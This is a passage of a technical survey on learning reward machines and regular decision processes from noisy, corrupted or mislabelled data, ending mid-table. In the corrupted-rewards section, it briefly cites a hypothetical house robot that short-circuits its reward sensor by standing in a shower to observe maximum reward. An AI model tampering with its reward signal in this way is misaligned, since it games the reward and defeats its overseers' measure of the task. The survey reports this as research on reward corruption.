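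Replacing the first distribution with a uniform one on [0.1, 0.9] removes the violation. The two distributions still fit into one interval, but both now have a mean of 0.5, so merging them does not change the expected reward.

Corazza and colleagues are convinced that many practical tasks meet the assumption. It always holds if every reward has noise of the same width, because two intervals of width 2ε_c with different centres can't fit into one interval of that width. It can fail when some rewards are much noisier than others, because the noisiest reward sets the tolerance for the entire machine.

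This is common, because in most of these tasks nearly every step earns exactly 0. If the widest reward distribution includes 0 and has a nonzero mean, the assumption fails. The learner may then be unable to distinguish a history that leads to the noisy reward from one that leads to a reward of 0.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

The original coffee task, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, is an extreme case of this problem. Its rewards of 0 and 1 are outside the paper's continuous setting, but the constraint |o − r| ≤ ε_c still makes sense for them.

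Both kinds of coffee have the same minimum and maximum reward. SRMI uses only the distances between rewards, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds, even after a million deliveries. A frequency test like ALERGIA's would separate them after far fewer deliveries.

The learner also fails to distinguish arriving with coffee from arriving without it. A transition that sometimes earns 0 and sometimes 1 requires a tolerance of at least 0.5. With that tolerance, an output of 0.5 on {o} is close enough to every reward in the office, including the 0 for arriving without coffee, so the smallest machine that fits has one state. The first rewarded delivery shifts its output for {o} up from 0, a later reward of 0 shifts it to 0.5, and after that there are no counterexamples.

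QRM learns from the outputs of the hypothesis instead of the rewards the robot received, so every arrival at the office appears to be worth 0.5. The robot stops fetching coffee, walks straight to the office, and earns nothing. The variant for asymmetric noise replaces 0.5 with an average of the rewards seen so far, but it still has only one state, so the robot has no reason to fetch coffee first.

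A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because no value of ε_c gives the right machine. Below 0.5, no output can be within ε_c of both 0 and 1, so two deliveries of A's coffee with the same labels and different rewards rule out every machine, as they do for JIRP. At 0.5 and above, the learner merges all three states that the task needs. Dohmen and colleagues' learner can handle these rewards because it counts how often each one occurs.

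### A gap smaller than the noise

In the tipping task, the tip ranges for A's and B's coffee overlap between 1.0 and 1.1, but together they span 0.3. This is more than 2ε_c = 0.2, so the task meets Assumption 1. SRMI can separate the two kinds of coffee only once it has tips for A's and B's coffee that differ by more than 0.2.

A's tip is 0.9 + x and B's is 1.2 − y, where x and y are each uniform between 0 and 0.2. The tips differ by 0.3 − x − y, which exceeds 0.2 only if x + y < 0.1. The points where this holds form a triangle of area 0.005 inside a square of area 0.04, so 12.5% of pairs reveal the difference. The other 87.5% are compatible with a single "holding coffee" state.

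Ten deliveries of each kind give many pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is far enough apart is about 98%. SRMI may take longer, because the solver uses only the counterexamples in X. If a low tip fitted the hypothesis when it arrived, SRMI stores it in A, where it can't force a new state.

When the noise is uniform and the gap between the means is small, halving the gap doubles the number of deliveries SRMI needs to detect the difference, while a comparison of averages needs four times as many. SRMI has this advantage because uniform noise makes extreme tips as common as any others. If each tip were instead the average of two uniform draws, the ranges would stay the same, but tips near the middle would be more common, and only one pair in 24 (about 4%) would reveal the difference. SRMI keeps the wrongly merged state for longer when extreme tips are rarer.

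### Setting the tolerance wrongly

All of this assumed that the learner had the correct tolerance. Here is what other values would do in the tipping task:

| Tolerance ε_c | Pairs of tips (one for A, one for B) that reveal a difference | Smallest machine that fits unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | none |
| 0.10 (correct) | 12.5% | 3 states |
| 0.12 | 4.5% | 3 states |
| 0.15 | 0% | 2 states |
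| 0.60 | 0% | 1 state |

If the tolerance is too small, ordinary noise looks like a contradiction. With ε_c = 0.05, two tips for A's coffee can share an output only if they differ by at most 0.1, and a quarter of all pairs differ by more. Like JIRP, SRMI then finds no machine if both deliveries had the same labels, and otherwise it may add states that only record the noise.

If the tolerance is too large, the opposite error occurs. At 0.15, the tips for both kinds of coffee fit into one range, and SRMI merges them permanently. The robot then loses 0.1 per cup whenever it picks A's coffee because A is a little nearer. At 0.6, the range also includes the reward of 0 for arriving without coffee, so the machine has only one state.

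When the noise on both rewards is equally wide, SRMI can tell them apart only if ε_c exceeds the true half-width of the noise by less than half the gap between the means. In the tipping task, that margin is 0.05. A user who knows the noise only roughly could easily be off by more, and the algorithm's output would not reveal the mistake, because the machine would still fit all the data and have few states.

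Setting the tolerance ε_c even slightly too high weakens the convergence result. With ε_c = 0.12, the predicted range covers all possible tips as soon as the estimated mean is within 0.02 of the true one, and that transition then produces no more counterexamples. Once this is true of every transition, SRMI stops re-estimating, and errors of up to 0.02 remain permanently. They matter only if two choices are almost equally good. Still, the proof requires ε_c to equal the half-width of the widest noise, and a sensor's specified error may be only an upper limit.

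Wrong labels cause contradictions for SRMI, as they do for JIRP, and no tolerance makes up for them. A faulty reward reading outside the tolerance causes the same kind of contradiction, so learners for corrupted rewards have to handle such outliers differently. Parac and colleagues sort the learners by the kind of uncertainty they handle: Dohmen and colleagues allow for it in the machine's transitions, Corazza and colleagues in the rewards, and their own method in the labels.

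### Mining and Harvest

Corazza and colleagues tested SRMI in two small environments against JIRP and a baseline that averages repeated trajectories before learning. They ran each method ten times independently on each task and measured success by cumulative reward, averaged over the last 100 episodes.

The Mining task involves equipment, ore and a market, and the ore can be gold or platinum. Corazza and colleagues draw one ore's price uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2 and the other's from 0.9 to 1.3. Gold has the higher range in their diagram, but platinum has it in a sentence of the text. SRMI reached what they describe as an optimal policy, with a reward of 1, faster than the baseline, which replayed each counterexample 20 times. JIRP timed out. The plots cover three million steps.

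Harvest is a farming task in which the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The field's condition at harvest, which can be good, medium or bad, affects the price. In the diagram of the true machine, one kind of sale earns a reward between 1.6 and 2.4, and one way of breaking the sequence brings a penalty between 0.8 and 1.2. SRMI learned an optimal policy within the 25,000 steps shown. JIRP timed out again, and the baseline got stuck.

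The baseline's five samples per trajectory are hard to collect in Harvest. Each step's label records the action and the field's condition before and after it, so the agent has to reproduce every change in the field to repeat a trajectory. The most likely change at each step has a probability of 0.8, so even the most likely ten-step trajectory recurs in only about one attempt in nine. Trajectories with a few unlikely changes are hundreds or thousands of times rarer.

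When the rewards had no noise, all three methods did equally well in both environments, so noise probably caused the failures of JIRP and the baseline, rather than some other feature of the tasks. Corazza and colleagues also conclude from the noise-free Mining test that SRMI has no runtime penalty, but their plots count steps in the environment and don't show how much computing time the solver used.

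In another comparison, SRMI did significantly better than two deep-learning agents. The first, a deep Q-network, took the last 200 labels as input, so it had a long memory but had to learn which events were relevant. The second was a hierarchical agent that learns separate policies for parts of a task. It had access to the structure of the true SRM, so a missing state can't explain why it did worse.

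These experiments measured reward, not whether the learned machine was correct. Neither the paper nor the documentation of its code, *Stochastic Reward Machines*, has a table of how many states SRMI learned. The true machines have five states in Mining and six in Harvest. With the correct tolerance, the proof rules out larger machines, but it doesn't establish how long a smaller machine with wrongly merged states might last.

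The reward curves for Mining can't show whether the learned machine distinguishes the two ores. The ores have mean prices of 1.0 and 1.1, and the noise is so wide that only one pair of sales in 32 reveals the difference. After ten sales of each ore, there is still about a 24% chance that no pair has revealed it. The agent would earn a reward of 1 by always selling the cheaper ore. That can be the best policy if the cheaper ore is closer, since discounting reduces later rewards. But an agent whose machine treated both ores alike would also go to the closer one, so its reward curve would look the same.

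## Corrupted rewards and constraints that may be broken at a cost, 2017–2026

Suppose the robot delivers A's coffee for a tip of 1.0, but the payment terminal drops the decimal point and records 10. SRMI requires every reward to lie within ε_c = 0.1 of the machine's output, so no state can fit both this reading and the ordinary tips. If another delivery had the same labels and a normal tip, no machine of any size can fit both. Otherwise, the solver may add a state just for the bad reading. A tolerance of 4.55 would cover the reading, but would also permanently merge A's coffee with B's.

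### What the rewards can't reveal

The problem is already hard when rewards depend only on the current state. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give each state a true reward and use a corruption function to turn it into the observed reward. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and then observes the maximum reward. They considered assuming that true and observed rewards differ by at most some ε, but all their examples violate that assumption.

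An agent's regret is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knows the environment. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the policy with the largest worst-case regret.

The proof pairs each explanation of the data with its opposite. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with true reward R(s) and corruption function C_s. Now replace R(s) with 1 − R(s), and C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x). The observed reward stays the same, because

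C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)).

In the office, either people want coffee and the keypad records their ratings correctly, or they hate coffee and the keypad reverses every rating. Over t steps, a policy's true rewards under these two explanations add up to t, so a higher reward under one means an equally lower reward under the other.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee that an agent can learn the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that tries to infer the true reward still has nearly the worst possible regret. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, in which case a majority of the observations must be correct.

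### Correcting random flips

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that corruption happens by chance, mostly at the same rates in every state. Let e₊ be the probability that the sensor reports a true 1 as 0, and e₋ the probability that it reports a true 0 as 1. The agent replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

- an observed 1 becomes (1 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋);
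- an observed 0 becomes −e₋ / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

With e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1, the surrogates are 1.5 and about −0.167. A true reward of 1 then gives 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 on average, and a true reward of 0 gives 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0. Q-learning with these surrogates converges to the best policy for the true rewards.

The correction makes the rewards more variable, so the agent needs more data. The bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², or about 2.8 in this example. When the two rates are equal, this factor equals the noise factor in Angluin and Laird's bound. For more than two reward values, Wang and colleagues use a matrix of error rates. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

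If the noise rates are unknown, the agent takes the most common reward for each state and action as the true one and counts the others as errors. Wang and colleagues report that this raised average scores on five Atari games by 84.6% at a noise rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. At 30%, however, the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

The vote works only if the true reward for each state and action is fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that random true rewards could produce the same observations as fixed rewards with errors, as with the faulty keypad. The vote also fails if the reward depends on history, because a missing state looks like noise, as it does in Angluin and Laird's estimate of the noise rate. Voting separately for each state of the reward machine would solve this, but the learner doesn't have the machine yet.

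Known error rates are more useful because, as long as the flips don't depend on history, the surrogate rewards have the right average after every history. A learner that compares average rewards could therefore use them.

### Faults that follow a pattern

Now suppose every cup earns a true reward of 1, but the keypad freezes after the first rating in each episode and reports 0 from then on. The observed rewards exactly match the rule of one rewarded cup per episode, so a learner finds the three-state machine for that rule, and more episodes only confirm it. The machine for the true rewards has two states. A robot that relies on the learned machine stops after one cup and misses every later reward.

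An ordinary reward machine can also output exactly the corrupted rewards whenever the fault follows a finite pattern, meaning that an automaton with m states reads each label and true reward and determines the reported reward. If the true reward machine has n states, the combined machine needs at most nm states, one for each pair (u, v) of a machine state and a fault state.

The one-cup machine may therefore describe either the office's real rule or a two-state task combined with a two-state fault. Both predict the same rewards for every label sequence, so no amount of data on labels and rewards can distinguish them. If there is a fault, a learner that favors fewer states would mistake it for part of the task, because the one-cup machine has three states and the task and fault have four in total.

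Everitt and colleagues' corruption function can't express this fault unless the environment's state includes whether the keypad has frozen, which is the memory the learner would have to discover. Their solution still works if someone in the kitchen can tell the robot whether the office liked the second cup. Without such a source, a learner has to assume that faults are rare and don't follow a pattern in the labels.

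### Paying to ignore a trace

Under that assumption, the learner can let the machine get some traces wrong and charge a price for each. It looks for the machine that minimizes

c × (number of states) + w × (number of traces it gets wrong).

For a fixed number of states, this is Angluin and Laird's rule of minimizing disagreements. The penalty c determines when adding a state is worthwhile. If w is infinite, the machine must reproduce every trace, as in JIRP.

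A MaxSAT solver can carry out this search. It takes hard constraints, which must hold, and soft constraints, each with a weight, and finds a solution that minimizes the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) uses MaxSAT to learn temporal formulas, such as "the robot reaches the office after the coffee machine", from traces marked positive or negative. Some of the marks may be wrong, so the user sets a limit κ on the fraction of traces the formula may misclassify. An earlier SAT-based method often timed out in the experiments, especially on data with 5% noise. The paper suggests applying the approach to other models learned with SAT solvers.

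JIRP's formula would need only a small change. The constraints on transitions would stay hard, and each trace i would get a switch g(i):

g(i) ∧ x(λ, p) → o(p, ℓ, r).

The solver can turn g(i) off for a penalty of w, and trace i then no longer restricts the machine's outputs. One switch per trace suits tasks with a single reward at the end. If an episode has 100 rewards and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 37% of episodes are free of errors, so giving every reward its own switch would be better.

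Allowing errors also makes the search harder. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) studies exact searches for automata when some of the accept-or-reject marks on the example strings are wrong. If all the marks are correct, a solver can start by finding a group of histories that all conflict with each other and giving each its own state. This shortcut fails when a wrong mark may have caused a conflict.

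The paper makes the solver number the states in a fixed order, so that it doesn't examine the same automaton many times under different numberings. An automaton with ten states and a fixed start state can be numbered in 362,880 ways. Unlike an evolutionary search, the solver can prove that no solution exists. It outperformed an evolutionary algorithm when the automaton, the noise level and the number of strings were all small.

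### How many traces buy a state

Suppose coffee normally earns a reward of 1, but the office rejects it if the robot has stepped on a decoration earlier in the episode. The machine needs an extra state to record that step. Let c = 10 and w = 1. If eight traces contain a decoration and a rejected cup, ignoring them incurs a penalty of 8, while adding the state incurs a penalty of 10. The learner therefore ignores the traces as faults and wrongly merges the needed state with another. With eleven such traces, adding the state incurs the smaller penalty. In general, a behaviour has to occur more than c/w times to get its own state.

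The same threshold applies to corrupted rewards. If the office accepts the coffee but stepping on a decoration makes the keypad report 0, eleven such traces are enough to make the learner wrongly add a state. Faults without a pattern are less of a problem, because adding states can't help the machine get both rewards right when two deliveries have the same labels but different rewards. But if the labels vary, a coincidence such as an odd number of steps may account for more than ten faulty rewards, and the learner then adds a state for it.

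With a fixed c/w, the result also depends on the amount of data. For example, if a true rule affects 1% of episodes and a patterned fault affects 0.1%, the learner adds a state for the rule after about 1,000 episodes and one for the fault after about 10,000, so it is right only in between. With a limit on the fraction of errors, such as κ = 0.5%, the machine has to represent the true rule but can leave out the fault, however many episodes there are. But if the fault is more common than the rule, no value of κ makes the learner keep the rule and ignore the fault.

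The penalties for ignoring a trace and for adding a state can both be interpreted in terms of probability. If a fault flips the reward of a trace with probability η, each ignored trace multiplies the likelihood by η/(1 − η), so the penalty for ignoring it is w = ln((1 − η)/η). Suppose the learner considers all sizes equally likely in advance, and all machines of the same size equally likely. With three labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 4,096 machines with two states and about 10 million with three, so the penalty for the third state is about ln(10,077,696/4,096) ≈ 7.8. At a fault rate of 1%, adding the third state is justified if it explains two traces that would otherwise be ignored. It must explain four at 10% and ten at 30%. The learner will therefore add states wrongly if the user underestimates the fault rate, and merge states wrongly if the user overestimates it.

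### Weighted examples for unreliable sensors

Parac and colleagues apply this trade-off to sensors that misreport events. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced their method, Prob-IRM, and the 2026 paper extends it to continuous environments. The errors are in the labels. In the 2026 version, the agent observes without error whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, and the reward is exactly 1 for a goal, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise.

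The learner works as follows:

1. It calculates the probability of each event from the sensor reading. A coffee sensor that is 99% accurate can still be wrong quite often when it fires, because only two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. The probability that the robot is really at one is about 0.65.
2. It draws ten possible label sequences from these probabilities for each episode, then removes empty labels and immediate repeats.
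3. It combines identical sequences into one example, with a weight that grows with the number of copies.
4. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, finds the machine with the lowest total of rule length and the weights of the examples it gets wrong.

Each example's weight is proportional to (k + 0.25k′)/n, where k is the number of times the learner drew the sequence, k′ is the number of times it generated the sequence from the current reward machine, and n is the number of examples with the same outcome (goal, dead end or incomplete). Dividing by n keeps a common outcome from outweighing a rare one.

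The generated sequences keep rare but valid behaviour from being mistaken for noise. A trained robot mostly repeats its best route, so other routes become rare in the data. In one of the harder tests, including these sequences made learning much faster.

Parac and colleagues give ILASP up to ten states from the start. They can't add states one at a time until the machine fits, as JIRP does, because a small machine can always fit if it ignores enough examples. The agent keeps a probability for each machine state. Because a single contradiction doesn't prove that the machine is wrong, the learner looks for a new machine when these probabilities predict the outcomes of episodes badly on average. It keeps the new machine only if its score is better.

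The main tests used sensors with confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%, and in most of them only the sensor for the first event in the task was unreliable. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten reward machine on coffee delivery, on coffee and mail delivery, and on three tasks in a continuous environment. On a task with four places to visit in order, its performance fell at 80% confidence, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult set of maps. ISA, an earlier learner that must fit every example, did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

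With all sensors at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, less well on four and very badly on five, because traces without errors become exponentially rarer as sequences get longer. Finding the machine also took more computing time when the sensors were noisy. For the four-place task, ILASP used on average 0.2% of the total running time with perfect sensors and 27% with sensors at 80%.

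In one test with several unreliable sensors, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. With the handwritten machine, false detections gradually led the agent to treat the task as finished, which could end the episode early. The learned machine was less sensitive to false detections, so a machine that differs from the true one can be more useful when its inputs are unreliable.

### A budget that is too small

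Parac and colleagues scale the weights of all examples to a fixed total, 3,200 in the main experiments. Each edge of the machine (a transition between two states) carries a penalty of 2, plus 1 for each condition on it. An edge with one condition has a penalty of 3, so it is worth including if it explains about 0.1% of the total weight. With a total of 100 or 200, the learner produced machines that were too small to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably.

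They also give an example in which the learner never chooses the correct machine, even with perfect labels and unlimited data. The task is to reach either A or B, the traces have a total weight of 10, and each edge adds a penalty of 6. The correct machine has two edges, so its penalty is 12. A machine that accepts only the more common goal has a penalty of 6 plus the weight of the other goal's traces, which is at most 5, for a total of at most 11.

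If the robot visits A and B about equally often, the learner can switch back and forth between the two wrong machines. The first few switches take two or three new traces each, but the number grows in the long run, and the hundredth machine in the example takes about 500 million. Parac and colleagues therefore consider endless switching unlikely in practice. Even when the switching stops, the machine leaves out one of the goals.

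### From wrong labels to wrong rewards

A wrong label and a wrong reward can give the solver the same trace. If the coffee sensor misses a pickup, a rewarded delivery appears as {o} with a reward of 1, and so does a false reward for arriving without coffee. The scoring, the counting of identical traces and the examples from earlier machines could therefore also be used for corrupted rewards.

The parts that rely on exact outcomes would need to change. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes reach the goal, and the reward reading is wrong in 1% of episodes. About 10 of the other 990 episodes will look like successes, so about half of the apparent successes are false. Because the learner divides by the number of examples with each outcome, these false successes get as much weight as hundreds of ordinary episodes. The test for when to relearn would also compare the machine's predictions with false outcomes.

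The learner could draw possible rewards at random, as Prob-IRM does with labels. In this example, a reported success has about a one-half chance of being real by Bayes' rule, so about half of the draws would treat the episode as a failure. But this calculation uses the reward sensor's error rate, which Wang and colleagues could estimate only for fixed rewards that don't depend on history.

Rewards that really are random remain a problem. Like Angluin and Laird's rule, this learner only counts errors. If A's and B's coffee have success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, predicting success for both minimizes errors, so the learner won't use separate states for them if there is any positive penalty for doing so.

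## State merging with guarantees on the amount of data, 2020–2026

Comparing frequencies can separate A's coffee from B's where counting errors can't, but Dohmen and colleagues prove only that their learner succeeds in the limit of infinite data. Since 2020, several groups have worked out how much data such comparisons need in a broader problem, where past events can affect both the agent's rewards and what it sees next.

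### Regular decision processes

Brafman and De Giacomo introduced the regular decision process (RDP) in 2019. In an RDP, a finite automaton reads the agent's history. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, write T(s | h, a) for the probability of observing s after history h and action a, and R(h, a, s) for the reward. T and R depend on h only through the automaton's state, which the agent does not see.

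Under this definition, h, a and s fix the reward completely. A random reward fits if the observation includes its outcome. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore treat each observation as a pair (o, r), where o is what the agent sees and r is its reward. If history h leads to state q, then

P(o, r | h, a) = e(q, a)(o, r),

where e is a table with one probability distribution for each state and action. When the robot enters the office with A's coffee, the pair is (office, 1) with probability 0.9 and (office, 0) with probability 0.1. With B's coffee, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A history-dependent random reward is therefore a special case of an RDP, as long as the reward has finitely many possible values and finitely many states can represent the history.

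The next state can depend on the reward, so an RDP can represent a coffee machine that breaks and then stays broken. But an RDP, like a reward-deterministic PRM, can't represent the lasting defect exactly.

Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) allow random rewards directly in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, but their model draws the reward and the observation independently given q and a. If the robot sometimes slips on its way into the office, its reward depends on whether it arrived, so the reward has to be part of the observation again.

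An RDP learner has more to learn than a reward machine learner. It can't assume that the robot's movements are Markovian, so its automaton must also track the robot's position. On a grid of 108 cells, the coffee task needs three reward machine states but about 324 RDP states. A large learned RDP therefore doesn't necessarily contain wrongly added states.

### One history at a time

Abadi and Brafman published the first algorithm for learning RDPs in 2020. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. The agent samples many histories and estimates what tends to follow each one. The algorithm groups histories with similar estimates, learns an automaton that outputs the right group for every history, and then plans with the estimated probabilities of each group.

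The algorithm can detect delayed differences even though it compares only the next step, because the automaton must also output the right group for longer histories. Two histories therefore need separate states if the same continuation takes them to different groups.

The algorithm chooses among candidate groupings with a score that weighs fit against size. A score that measures fit by likelihood can separate A's coffee from B's. Each pair of deliveries, one of each kind, adds about 0.065 to the log-likelihood advantage of separate states. If the penalty for an extra state is 8, the advantage outweighs it after about 125 deliveries of each kind. When two histories are alike, chance produces an advantage that large only about once in 16,000 comparisons.

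The number of histories is a problem because, as Ronca and De Giacomo point out, the algorithm relies on statistics for single traces, each of which may be exponentially rare. Ten choices between two options give 1,024 histories. ALERGIA's test needs 185 visits for each of the two coffees. At 185 visits per history, ten choices would take about 190,000 episodes and twenty would take about 194 million.

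### The first polynomial guarantee

Ronca and De Giacomo avoid this by learning a probabilistic automaton and pooling histories as they go. Their agent explores by choosing every action with equal probability, and with probability p it stops and starts a new episode. Under this policy the RDP produces random strings, each symbol of which consists of an action, an observation and a reward. If the automaton is in state q, it emits the symbol (a, s, r) with probability

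((1 − p) / |A|) · P(s, r | q, a),

where |A| is the number of actions. The first factor is the same in every state. Uniform exploration therefore avoids the error in which a learner adds states because the robot favours coffee machine A after a delivery. Once the agent has learned the automaton, it combines it with the observations to form an ordinary Markov decision process and finds a good policy for that. It repeats the whole procedure as more data comes in.

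The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policies from some point on earn within ε of the best possible value. The number of steps needed, counting both actions and computation, is polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and seven quantities that describe the task:

- the number of actions |A|, the largest reward, and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor;
- the number of automaton states n;
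- 1/ρ, where the reachability ρ is the smallest probability with which a random agent gets to any reachable state within n steps;
- 1/η, where η is the smallest nonzero probability of any observation;
- 1/μ, where the distinguishability μ is the smallest gap between two states in the probability of their most revealing future trace.

A small ρ means the agent rarely reaches some state, and a small η means it rarely sees some transition. In both cases it collects little data about part of the automaton. A small μ means the data barely distinguishes two states.

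Ronca and De Giacomo illustrate these quantities with an agent that crosses a grid two cells wide. In each column an enemy waits in one of the two cells, with odds that swap whenever the agent hits an enemy, and the agent earns 1 for each enemy it avoids. Modeling m columns requires 2m states, one for each combination of column and current odds. Here ρ is 1/2, because a random agent hits the enemy half the time and so is equally likely to face either set of odds. The difficulty of the task depends mostly on how far apart the two sets of odds are.

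A bound that is polynomial in these quantities can still be exponential in the length of the task. If reaching a state takes ten correct turns, with two options at each, 1/ρ is 1,024. Distinguishability shrinks in the same way, because μ includes the probability that random actions produce the trace that reveals the difference. If the office is five moves from the coffee machines and the robot can move in four directions, the gap between A's and B's coffee is 0.2/4⁵, or about 0.0002, even though the rewards at the office door differ by 0.2.

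Ronca and De Giacomo show that, assuming noisy parity is hard to learn, no algorithm has such a guarantee if any one of these quantities is left out. The ability to act doesn't remove this obstacle, because in an RDP the environment may control the lamps, so that the robot can only watch them.

### Promoting and merging candidates

Underneath these results is AdaCT, an algorithm by Balle, Castro and Gavaldà for learning probabilistic automata. In 2023, Cipollone and colleagues adapted it to RDPs with a fixed episode length H and called the result AdaCT-H. It works offline, from a fixed set of episodes that some earlier policy produced. Deb and colleagues give the procedure:

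1. AdaCT-H starts with one state, which holds all the episodes.
2. For every state at step t, and every action and observation that follow it, the algorithm creates a candidate state. The candidate holds the remaining parts of the episodes that passed through it.
3. It promotes the candidate with the most episodes to a real state.
4. It compares each remaining candidate with the states it has already promoted at this step. If the candidate differs from all of them, it becomes a new state. Otherwise the algorithm merges it with a state that it doesn't differ from and pools their episodes.
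5. It moves on to step t + 1.

To compare two sets of remainders, AdaCT-H looks at every possible beginning of a remainder and calculates how often it occurs in each set. The largest difference between the two frequencies is the distance. The sets differ when

distance ≥ √( 2 ln(8(ARO)^ℓ / δ) / m ).

Here A, R and O are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations, ℓ is the number of steps left, and m is the size of the smaller set. The term (ARO)^ℓ is needed because the algorithm checks so many beginnings at once that chance alone would produce a large difference in one of them.

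Suppose a coffee task has three actions, three observations and two rewards, and δ is 0.05. If delivery is the only step left, an observed gap of 0.20 passes the threshold after about 400 deliveries of each coffee, compared with 185 for ALERGIA. With 20 steps left, the same gap would need about 3,100 deliveries of each. As with ALERGIA, a candidate with very few episodes can't pass the threshold, so the algorithm merges it with an existing state even if the two differ.

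AdaCT-H never compares states at different steps, because every episode has the same length and the number of remaining steps is part of the state. "Empty-handed at step 12" and "empty-handed at step 13" are therefore separate states, and deliveries observed at one step don't improve the algorithm's estimates for the other. In a 100-step episode, one reward machine state can have up to 100 copies. These copies are correct by the definition of an episodic RDP, but they split the data.

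### How the data needed grows with a smaller gap

Murjani and Patel quote the number of episodes in Cipollone and colleagues' theorem as

N = 21 ln(8QAO/δ) · √(H ln(2ARO)) / (d_min μ₀).

Q is the number of states, and δ is now the probability that the whole procedure fails. d_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the earlier policy reaches a candidate. It replaces ρ because the learner can't choose its own actions. The distinguishability μ₀ also depends on that policy. Cipollone and colleagues also assume that the earlier policy sometimes takes every action the best policy would take. If the robot never fetched coffee from B, no analysis of its episodes could show that B was better.

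This formula appears to give too small an N when the gap is small. Suppose each episode has one delivery, A's and B's coffee are equally common, and their success rates are 0.90 and 0.89, so μ₀ is 0.01. With four states and 95% confidence, N is about 97,000 episodes, or 49,000 deliveries of each coffee. With that many deliveries, the test's threshold is about 0.02, twice the true gap. The observed gap has a standard error of only 0.002, so it almost never reaches the threshold, and AdaCT-H nearly always merges the two kinds of coffee.

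The problem lies in how Deb and colleagues' proof, which follows Cipollone and colleagues' proof, gets from visits to episodes. Its lemmas require a number of visits proportional to 1/μ₀² for each candidate. The proof inserts that number into a condition for estimating how common the candidate is. The condition contains only the square root of the number of visits, so 1/μ₀² becomes 1/μ₀. The resulting N is enough to estimate how common the candidate is, but it doesn't guarantee the required visits.

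Dividing the required visits by d_min gives a number of episodes proportional to 1/(d_min μ₀²), the usual growth for a comparison of two frequencies. In the example, a reliable test needs nearly a million deliveries of each coffee. The theorems still show that the amount of data is polynomial, but the power is higher than they state.

### Comparing sets of futures

AdaCT-H's distance is based on one exact beginning at a time, and each may be very rare. Deb and colleagues show this in the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. A signal at the start indicates whether the reward is in the upper or the lower arm, and the agent must remember it until the end. From the middle of the corridor, an agent that moves at random can discover which signal it saw by returning to the start or by reaching one of the arms. The probability of any single such path falls exponentially as the corridor gets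 longer. In their example, six steps from the start, the most revealing path has a probability of 0.5⁶, or about 0.016.

Deb and colleagues solve this by comparing the probabilities of whole sets of futures. They call such a set a language, as in automata theory, and define the distance between two states as the largest difference in probability for any language in a chosen class. One language is the set of futures in which the signal for the upper arm appears again at some point. It includes every path back to the start, so in a long episode its probability is close to 1 after one signal and 0 after the other.

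The class they use in their experiments has only simple languages, each about one action, one reward or one feature of an observation. The number of languages, |X|, grows linearly with the number of actions, rewards and features and doesn't depend on the episode length. The new threshold replaces 8(ARO)^ℓ with 4|X|. For the coffee task with 20 steps left, |X| is about 24, and a gap of 0.20 exceeds the threshold after about 380 visits instead of 3,100. The gap is also larger, because the language "the robot earns a 1" covers every route to the office.

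If the class of languages is too simple, the learner merges states that it should keep separate. For example, one office might accept A's coffee 90% of the time and B's 70%, while another accepts A's 70% of the time and B's 90%. If the robot delivers equally often to both offices, each kind of coffee earns a reward 80% of the time. Every simple language then has the same probability for A's and B's coffee, so the learner merges the states for the two coffees however much data it has. To separate them, it would need a language that combines an observation with a reward, such as "the robot earns a 1 in the first office". Deb and colleagues define a hierarchy of classes that includes such combinations, but the user has to choose the level, and their theorem assumes that the chosen class can separate all states.

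A larger class of languages does not always solve the problem, as noisy parity shows. The language that separates "odd so far" from "even so far" depends on the hidden subset of lamps, and 100 lamps have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. A class with all of these languages would need a moderate amount of data, because the threshold depends on |X| only through its logarithm. But the algorithm would take far too long, because it would have to check each language.

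Deb and colleagues' other improvement saves memory by replacing the separate count that AdaCT-H normally stores for every observed future with a Count-Min-Sketch, a small table in which several futures share each counter. Each row assigns futures to counters in a different random way. To look up a future's count, the algorithm takes the lowest of that future's counters, which is never below the true count but may be above it. Five rows of 272 counters keep the error for any one future within 1% of the total count, with 99% probability. Allowing for these errors roughly doubles the test's threshold and roughly quadruples the amount of data it needs. The test still checks every future, so the sketch saves no time.

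### State counts in five environments

Deb and colleagues compared their two versions with FlexFringe, an established program for learning automata by state merging. FlexFringe uses heuristics that make it fast but void its guarantees. For each method, the table gives the number of states learned and the average reward of the resulting policy:

| Environment | FlexFringe | Count-Min-Sketch | Simple languages |
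|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with enemies | 11 states, 1.0 | 11 states, 1.0 | 11 states, 1.0 |
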